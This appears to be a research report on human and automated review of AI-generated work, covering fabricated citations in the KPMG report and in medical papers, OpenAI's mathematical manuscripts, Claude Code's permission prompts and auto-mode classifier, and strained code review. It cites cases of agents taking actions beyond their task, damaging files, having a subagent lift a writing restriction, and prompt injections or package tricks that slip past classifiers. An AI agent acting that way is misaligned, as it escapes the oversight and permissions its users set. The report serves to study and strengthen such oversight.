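People wrote the next three works with the help of AI tools and submitted or published them under their own names. These cases are evidence about reviewers, because somebody could have stopped the errors before release. Since no autonomous pipeline produced the works, they offer little evidence about how errors pass between agents.

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines the KPMG report's 45 citations and finds that only five accurately point to real sources. Another 28 can be matched to a real source but have an altered title, author or date, and the remaining 12 are too vague to match with confidence.

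GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells the tool it used to find the errors, and its article ends by inviting readers to try the tool. It also counts a real source with a paraphrased title as a possible hallucination, which others might consider careless formatting. The figure of five is therefore less damaging than it sounds.

The stronger evidence comes from 33 citations for which GPTZero compared KPMG's claim with the matching source. GPTZero labeled 12 sources as supporting the claim, seven as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. KPMG's report describes a Japanese railway using AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but cites a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. In another case, the "agents" in the source are human employees. Anyone can confirm such mismatches without GPTZero's software.

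The two sets of labels also show that a citation's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its source supports the claim. Only one of the five accurate citations leads to a source that fully supports KPMG's statement, compared with six of the 16 that GPTZero calls hallucinations. A reviewer who checked only whether the references were correct would have accepted four citations whose sources don't fully support the claim and questioned six whose sources do.

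According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the Financial Times verified the errors in KPMG's report, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed the report's claims about them. Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies* reports that KPMG withdrew it in response. GPTZero suspects from the errors that nobody at the firm had checked the citations, claims or sources, though people at KPMG may have read the report for other things.

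By then the report had been public for months. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated its claims, and chatbots were citing it. An agent searching the web could find one of these claims in a newspaper, attributed to KPMG but without the weak footnote.

### Fabricated references in medical papers

The largest count of false references that got past editors comes from a research letter in The Lancet, a medical journal, in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method:

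1. A program took each reference that carried an identifier, a code that should lead to one particular publication, and retrieved the record behind it.
2. It compared the title and other details in that record with those in the citing paper.
3. It passed any mismatches through filters that removed likely false alarms.
4. It searched for the remaining titles in four databases, including Google Scholar. A title that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated, and one that existed under a different identifier counted as an ordinary error.

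The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

The total could be too high or too low. The system's precision was 91%, so if that applies to the final list, roughly 360 of the 4,046 references may not be fabricated. The audit could verify only 97.1 million of the 126 million references it collected, so it may also have missed some fabricated ones. *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, complained to Retraction Watch that the letter leaves out considerable detail about how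 the AI system works. The growth is probably more reliable than the total because the audit used the same method for all the years.

It is less clear how much of the growth comes from AI, because the audit did not establish how the authors had worked. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the new language models would have reached print, but Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in what the databases index as other possible causes.

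The audit can't show how likely errors are to escape peer review either, because, like Wu's collection of incidents, it contains only the errors that got through. Editors evidently do catch some, since publishers told Nature that they are seeing more fabricated and inaccurate citations in submissions.

At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the published papers with fabricated references, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Two former journal editors argue in a commentary that any paper with a fabricated reference should be retracted. Topaz thinks a correction may be enough when a paper has one or two that are incidental to its findings. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two, but the audit did not separate incidental references from important ones, as a critic told Retraction Watch.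 One of the other papers had 18 fabricated references out of 30.

### The editor who looked up a reference

Topaz started the audit after an AI tool he had used to polish a paper inserted a reference to a study that did not exist. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that the reference passed several layers of peer review before one editor caught it. Topaz told MedPage Today (2026) that the editorial staff had informed him the citation didn't lead to a source. Fortune calls this a near-miss because the journal questioned the reference before publication.

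Topaz has studied AI for 15 years and knew that such tools invent references, and the reviewers presumably knew the paper's subject. This knowledge wasn't enough, because the fake references in his audit also fit their topic, name real researchers and have plausible dates. Even a careful reader can't tell whether such a study exists without looking it up.

Peer reviewers usually don't check a whole paper for errors. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments and doesn't expect them to verify every line. In medicine, systematic reviews have found an error in roughly one of every four references, which Topaz and colleagues take as a sign that checking references is not a standard part of peer review. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that "most people assume someone is checking."

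Spot-checking references doesn't help much. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance (5/40) of finding it. A program can look up all 40, which is why Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run such a check before peer review begins.

The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did much better than the reviewers of Topaz's paper, partly because their task was different. They could reject a paper for a single serious fault, and there were several. They also knew the subject well enough to recognize a copied method or a circular measure, and they checked each conclusion against the experiments behind it. Reviewers who read mainly for argument and style can approve a sound argument that relies on a study nobody conducted.

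Even so, the experts might have missed a single fabricated reference. They don't mention in their reviews that they looked up every citation, and the study included no planted fabrications to test them. The editor who caught Topaz's mistake needed no medical knowledge to do so and might not have noticed a circular measure. A statement that a person reviewed a text is therefore worth little, apart from any legal effect, unless it specifies what the person checked.

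Some errors can be caught only by a reviewer who both checks the source and understands the subject. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that invented references are the easier part of the problem. He worries more about citations to real work that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. KPMG, for example, gave an accurate reference to a real article about UBS, but the article doesn't describe an AI agent. Only a person who opens the article and knows what an AI agent is will notice.

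### Hundreds of mathematical papers at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, far more than experts could review in the way Nguyen and Africa did. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors.

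Many do have a formal proof, written in a programming language called Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results. (Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives a figure of 300, which is 42% of the manuscripts, so the percentage may refer to those.)

A proof in an ordinary paper is written in prose and formulas, and the author leaves out steps that an expert can fill in. In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and the proof as code, with nothing left out. Lean then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what has already been proved. If it accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the definitions and axioms, and no referee has to search the argument for gaps. This is a much stronger check than approval by an LLM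 judge, because Lean applies fixed rules and confident writing can't affect the result.

Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one that the paper claims. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, and subtraction stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is correct for subtraction as Lean defines it, but a paper that reported the result as a fact about ordinary subtraction would be wrong. In research mathematics, the definitions are longer and such a difference is harder to see. The code might also include an extra assumption that makes a famous problem much easier.

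Someone who knows the field therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the paper, which is the same kind of work as comparing KPMG's claims with their sources. The reader must also check that the code adds no axioms of its own, and judge whether the result is new and matters.

If the same model writes both the paper and the code, it can carry a misunderstanding of the problem into both, and the two will then agree despite the error. In an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that had found the arguments also translated them into Lean.

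In September, OpenAI published a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. (It is not one of the 722 manuscripts.) Anders Hansen, a Cambridge researcher, and his team found that the written proof and its Lean code don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but nobody has formally checked the written proof.

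The October manuscripts needed corrections within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These numbers aren't an error rate, since nobody has read most of the manuscripts closely.

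Other complaints concern faults that a formal proof would not fix. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers found nonsensical explanations, as well as results that others had already published. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes one mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that a group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

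If an expert needs two days for each manuscript, which would be quick for research mathematics, reviewing all 719 would take one person 1,438 working days, or about six and a half years. If 300 of them have a formal proof, and comparing the formal statement with the paper takes half a day, the total falls to 988 days, of which 838 go to the manuscripts without a formal proof. These times are assumptions, but they suggest that formalising the rest would save more work than speeding up the comparison of formal statements with papers.

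OpenAI handled a later result differently. On 26 October it announced that its model had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, in a 1,147-page proof. It gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, who said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. In this release review, the reviewers know the subject and can hold the work back. Mathematicians have criticised the secrecy because, until the committee finishes, nobody else can look for errors it might miss.

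## Approving agents' commands and code changes at high volume

The physicists on OpenAI's committee have a single proof to judge, but a programmer who supervises a coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of small actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. Review at this volume has two separate limits. People pay less attention when they answer many similar requests in a row, so even a reviewer with plenty of time can approve a dangerous command out of habit. Reviewers can also get through only so many items, and an alert one can still have 50 code changes waiting.

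### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it shows the user each command or file edit and waits for approval before carrying it out. Some of these commands are external releases. For example, a command that uploads a file to a public website takes effect as soon as the user clicks "approve".

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most of them. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%.

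A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands, and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what share of the dangerous commands people reject, which ordinary usage records don't show.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or delivery pressure and need not mean growing trust. It also proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

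In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The sample is not representative and the answers are self-reported, but people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness.

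Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't reveal the effect (a few reports belong to both groups). Such a prompt might show only `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains. The approver would need to see that code, just as the reviewer of the Boeing report needs the filing.

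### One dangerous command in each session

To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

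The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in the table are calculated from these.

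| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person approve whatever the classifier lets through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped in this test from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. The second check mostly found what the first had already found, as with the repeated checks in Singh and Pawar's pipeline.

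The testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the study's most direct evidence of approval fatigue, though each tester met only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. The post doesn't say how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If the swap came late mainly for people who clicked through quickly, part of the decline reflects differences between the testers rather than fatigue.

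The 13.6% may be too high or too low for ordinary work. The testers had no project of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful, but they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. It is also unclear how much programming they knew. The post calls them professional testers, while a chart caption that Willison reproduces calls them developers.

Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. It wanted Claude Code to work for longer without interruption, and the same post advertises that auto mode users at business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour but asks for independent verification of the company's security claims. The gap between 13.6% and 89%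 is too large for small flaws in the design to explain, so the ranking is more believable than either number.

Anthropic's data from real sessions support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

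### When people stop more

People did much better in a small study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in everyday language. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

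That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test, but the two figures don't measure the same skill. Yan's sessions were short, more than a third of the prompts concerned an unrequested action, and participants didn't need to read shell commands. Some of the unrequested actions were arguably welcome. When the assistant offered to phone the airport and confirm the flight, 30 of 34 participants in this group said yes. The group blocked about 68% of the other unrequested actions.

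A second group in the study received fewer prompts because a model allowed eight of the 18 actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants approved almost half of the seven. They blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the group that answered all 18 prompts. The difference may well be chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

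A third group wrote standing rules in advance, one each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. An "ask" rule saves no attention because it leaves the decision for later, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

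Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans may contain no errors, since a user may prefer another approach, remember a missing requirement, or change their mind on seeing the work laid out. Nobody knows how many of the accepted plans were bad. But a user who rejects a plan has probably read at least some of it, while a click on a command doesn't show that the user read it.

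The amount of information in each prompt is probably part of the reason. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval systems and finds that plans and previews of file changes carry the most information, while most prompts in use show a raw command on one line. A plan is also written for a person and appears once per task. But an agent can still depart from an approved plan or carry out a reasonable step in a harmful way.

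### The classifier that replaced most prompts

Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments. In August it became the default for individual and team subscribers. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

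Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without calling the classifier, because users can review such edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons about the action before deciding. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode involves the user again.

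Anthropic measured the errors of the March version on three collections of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Blocked although harmless | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed although dangerous | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed although dangerous | 5.7% |

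The 17% comes from the most realistic cases, but there are only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 89% in the August study comes from a later version tested on commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the two results aren't evidence that the classifier improved. Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and the classifier's miss rate on those fell from 12% to 7% after repairs.

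In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" has not given permission to overwrite the project's version history, though the request can sound like it. This resembles the false endorsement in the AI Village, where a polite refusal turned into approval. The error is hard to remove because people do give vague instructions and expect the agent to work out the details.

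Unlike the LLM judges that did badly without a source, this classifier is deliberately given less material. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and a prompt injection in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't check where the agent's information came from, such as whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" looked up that name or made it up.

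Anthropic had to add checks for pipelines in which one agent delegates tasks to another. The delegated instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything in it looks as if the user had asked for it. The classifier checks each task at the handoff, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It checks again when the result comes back, in case the second agent has read a prompt injection in the meantime. This second check only attaches a warning for the first agent, and Singh and Pawar's analyst agent often passed on false figures despite such notes.

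If one action in 1,000 is again assumed to be dangerous, the March error rates imply that in 10,000 actions the classifier would block roughly eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. If a person had to decide on each of these 48 blocked actions, about one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 under manual approval. That makes the prompts worth reading, although Yan's second group shows that people can approve many actions even when they should reject most of them. About two dangerous actions would run without anyone seeing a prompt, whereas a person who answered all 10,000 prompts and caught 13.6% of the dangerous actions would let through eight or nine.

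Someone who actually reads every command may do better than either. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such people, and both posts advise users to review actions on important infrastructure themselves. Willison describes an attack in which an outside software package's instructions include fetching some files with a second package, which steals data. Neither a reader nor a classifier would easily catch this, because every command looks like normal set-up work. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which works even when nobody recognises the attack.

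### A company that doubled its code changes

Auto mode leaves the content of the code to whoever reviews the pull request, and those reviewers are short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

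The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests submitted per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to developers' own use of AI, because the total also includes the effects of company-wide changes in the same months. In their main estimate, a developer's own use multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

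The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were submitting code. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
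| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code. If the volume of pull requests tripled while the share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold. The number with a written comment grew by about two thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

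A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, especially if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the small mistakes. The table therefore gives an upper limit on how much review depth the company lost. But reviewers are unlikely to have read twice as many changes as closely as before and found less to say.

Review also became slower where it remained thorough. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the decision than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests fell again only because more of them had no commented review.

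Surveys suggest that the company is not unusual. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before AI-assisted coding and 19% said less often. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

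The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few very active accounts may explain it. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

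Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and finding the volume easier to handle. Developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty, probably because people with too many reviews are more likely to turn to it. Most users thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but the volume can still be hard to handle if the amount of work grows faster than reviews speed up.

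### Flat revert rates

The share of the company's pull requests that revert an earlier change fell slightly after review became thinner, whereas one would expect it to rise if much more bad code were getting through. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate changed little, from 91% to 85%, but it is weaker evidence about quality because it depends on approval, which had become more lenient.

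This is reassuring about one kind of error, the kind that gets noticed even without review because it crashes a product or blocks other developers. A large increase in such errors would probably have led to more reverts. He and colleagues therefore claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

It does not show that somebody caught the errors. A revert happens only if a change is defective, a person notices the defect and traces it to that change, and the team decides to undo the change instead of repairing it:

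revert rate = share of defective changes × chance of noticing and tracing the defect × chance of choosing a revert

If 4% of changes are defective, and people find half of these and revert every one they find, the revert rate is 2%. If the defective share rises to 6% and people find only a third, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an undiscovered defect has doubled from 2% to 4%.

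The example matters because people who read the code are the ones who would notice and trace a defect, and fewer people now read it. Like Wu's collection of silent failures, the count includes only what somebody found. Teams may also repair more and revert less now that an agent can write a fix in minutes. He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage level of April 2026, AI use multiplied a developer's bug fixes by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repair old mistakes or new ones.

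### A queue for one reviewer

A simple model from queueing theory shows why a doubled load does more than double the wait. Suppose that one reviewer can complete an average of 10 reviews a day, that pull requests arrive at random, and that review times vary randomly around their average (in the standard model, both follow an exponential distribution). If μ is the number of reviews the reviewer can complete in a day and λ the number that arrive, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

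W = 1 / (μ − λ)

This holds only if λ is smaller than μ. The average number of pull requests waiting or under review is λ × W.

| Arrivals a day | Possible reviews a day | Average time to the end of review | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 2 days | 19 |
| 16 | 10 | grows without limit | about 6 more each day |
| 16 | 18 | half a day | 8 |

When eight pull requests arrive a day, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. Each review takes a tenth of a day, but a pull request still takes half a day to get through because arrivals are uneven. Some days bring twelve requests and others four, and the reviewer can't use a quiet day to review code that nobody has submitted yet. At 9.5 arrivals a day, the reviewer has so little slack that the backlog from a busy morning takes days to clear. Adding just 1.5 requests a day therefore quadruples the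 delay, from half a day to two days.

Doubling the load, as happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, means 16 requests arrive each day. A reviewer who completes 10 a day falls behind by six more every day. To keep up, the reviewer has to complete more than 16 a day, so each review must be more than 37.5% shorter (1 − 10/16). If the reviewer spends an eight-hour day only on reviews, each must take less than 30 minutes instead of 48. Bringing the wait back to half a day requires 18 reviews a day, or just under 27 minutes each.

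Real queues don't grow forever, because people change what they do. The organisation can add a second reviewer, and two people sharing one queue of 16 requests a day would finish each in a little over a quarter of a day. It can also shorten the reviews or let some changes through unread. Figures from He and colleagues suggest that their company did both.

Whether a reviewer misses fewer errors by reading ten of the 16 changes at full length or by hurrying through all 16 depends on how quickly reviews get worse as they get shorter. Suppose a 48-minute review catches 80% of the errors in a change. Reading ten randomly chosen changes at that pace catches half of all errors. Reading all 16 in under 30 minutes each is better only if the hurried reviews still catch more than half, which none of these studies measured. Reading ten at full length catches more than half if the reviewer can tell which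 ten are most likely to do harm.

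## Where to place review points before external release

The six cases differ in when someone noticed the error and what that person could do about it. Research and publishing has two rows in the table because experts rejected the agents' papers in time, while KPMG's faulty citations reached the public.

| Case | Who noticed | When | Sources at hand | Power to stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
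| False figures in financial reports | Programs, as no person took part | Inside the pipeline | The true values | Handoff checks could send corrections, the end check could do nothing |
| Personal assistant | Its owner | After delivery | Notes, logs and code | None over a delivered message |
| AI Village emails | Sage's staff and some recipients | After sending | Staff had the agents' logs, recipients only the email | Sage could have held the emails but had no review step |
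| Malicious pull request | A student, then the maintainer | Before the merge | The code | The student could warn, the maintainer could refuse |
| Papers written by agents | Two experts | Before publication | The papers and their own work on the same questions | They could reject |
| KPMG report | GPTZero, then journalists and organisations named in it | Months after publication | The cited sources | None |
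| Permission prompts | 13.6% of the testers | Before the command ran | The text of the command | Every tester could block |

In the two cases that went best, the pull request and the agents' papers, people examined the work itself before release and could refuse it. The testers could also refuse before release, but most of them approved anyway. KPMG's critics had good sources but came too late to stop the release.

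The procedure below has five steps. Each rests on separate evidence, and nobody has tested them together.

### Listing every route out of the system

An organisation first lists everything its agents can do that affects outsiders, such as sending email, merging code, publishing packages or posting comments. The list should start from the passwords and network access the agents actually have, because their instructions describe only what they are supposed to do. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, a malicious package reached PyPI through a connection that, according to the prompt, did not exist.

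Some routes out of a system are easy to overlook. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that writes literature reviews. The team found that a shared program in its own code sends a developer's email address to an outside publication database with each request by default.

Each route then gets a review point or is closed. Staff need time to write the list and to update it whenever the agents get a new tool. Closing a route also removes its benefits. For example, the AI Security Institute had left the internet open in its test so that agents could download tools.

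### Checking facts at the first handoff

The second step is to compare the first agent's facts with their sources before another agent uses them. Singh and Pawar provide the best support for this, since their first check flagged most of the false figures.

*FinVerify* (2026), a framework for verifying the claims of financial agents, reports that 145 agent errors (76.3%) involved missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only two (1.1%) were errors of arithmetic or accounting. Matching the number alone is not enough, because a figure can appear in the filing but belong to a different company, year or unit. The first agent should therefore supply all three with each number, and the check should compare them too.

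When no source exists, a system can look for agreement among models. *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents SeqCV, which works through subtasks in order and accepts each short stretch of text only if different models support it. If they don't, it discards the text and splits the subtask into smaller ones. Accuracy on reasoning and coordination tasks was up to 30% higher than with existing systems. Agreement is a reasonable test for a step in a calculation, because other models can work through it. It is a much weaker test for Boeing's costs, because the models would have to remember them and different models often give the same wrong answer.

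The check should also hold the work until someone has corrected the text itself, because in Singh and Pawar's pipeline a note to the next agent was often not enough. Such a program costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to obtain the filing and keep the comparison working when formats change. If the facts are not numbers, a person may have to compare them.

### Keeping sources attached

Each fact should keep its source as later agents rewrite it. For a figure from a filing, the record can be the document, the page and the original wording. A calculated figure, such as the 8.3% increase in Boeing's costs, also needs its formula and inputs. The Heifer emails showed why the record has to lead to the original document and not to another agent's account of it.

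Error messages need the same treatment. An evening digest in Wu's assistant failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Daytime jobs had used up a backup model provider's free quota, but three programs passed the error along and each dropped part of the explanation, so the alert gave Wu nothing to act on.

Provenance requires a stricter format, which can break. One of Wu's programs identified the parts of a model's answer by their position. When the model left out a line, every later part moved up by one, and messages went out with a separator as the title. Naming each part avoids this problem.

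A complete record saves the reviewer from searching for the cited page, but it doesn't prove the claim. A real page may not support the sentence that cites it, as happened in KPMG's report.

### Approving plans and irreversible actions

People should approve the plan before work starts, and afterwards only actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a package or overwriting a project's version history. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual permission requests, which suggests that they give plans more attention. Making fewer requests also limits approval fatigue.

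An approved plan needs a second approval when the agent changes it. One of the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three ways to control a model's personality traits. It tried the first, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The researchers had tried to prevent this by barring writing for the first 48 hours, but a subagent could lift the restriction by rating the exploration sufficient.

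Both agents in that study gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and the experts graded the papers only after the runs had ended. A short consultation when an agent dropped its main aim might have redirected days of work. This is a guess because the study had no such review point.

The main drawback of this step is delay. An agent that reaches an irreversible action at night has to find other work or sit idle until morning, and its request joins the reviewer's existing queue.

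### A release review that can hold the output

At the last review point, a person receives the finished product with its sources, and nothing goes out without that person's approval. The maintainer of myNetwork had this control because only a maintainer could merge the code. The AI Village's current rule is weaker because it relies on the agent to ask for approval. A stronger arrangement gives the email password to a separate program that sends only what a person has approved.

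The reviewer should examine the exact file that will be released, and any change after approval should cancel the approval. In a test run of PARIS, an AI reviewer had already checked the manuscript when the export step produced a document with wrongly numbered figures. Five images had the numbers 1 to 5 drawn into them, but they were numbered 2 to 6 in the text because another diagram had become the first figure. The coordinating agent noticed the mismatch only in the final PDF.

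The stop mechanism also has to work when the system has failed. During a nine-hour outage of Wu's assistant, three alarms failed, each for a different reason. One failed because a quiet-hours filter also silenced the emergency channel. Wu now requires alarms to use a route that the failing component can't take down.

A release review with sources is usually the most expensive of the five steps, because every product needs an informed reviewer. An organisation that produces a lot of text has to decide which products to review this way.

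### How to spend 100 reviewer hours

The rates in the following example are invented. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 documents, 50 of which contain a fabrication, and 100 reviewer hours are available.

Reading everything gives the reviewers six minutes per document. If they catch 30% of the faulty documents at this speed, they stop 15 and the other 35 are released.

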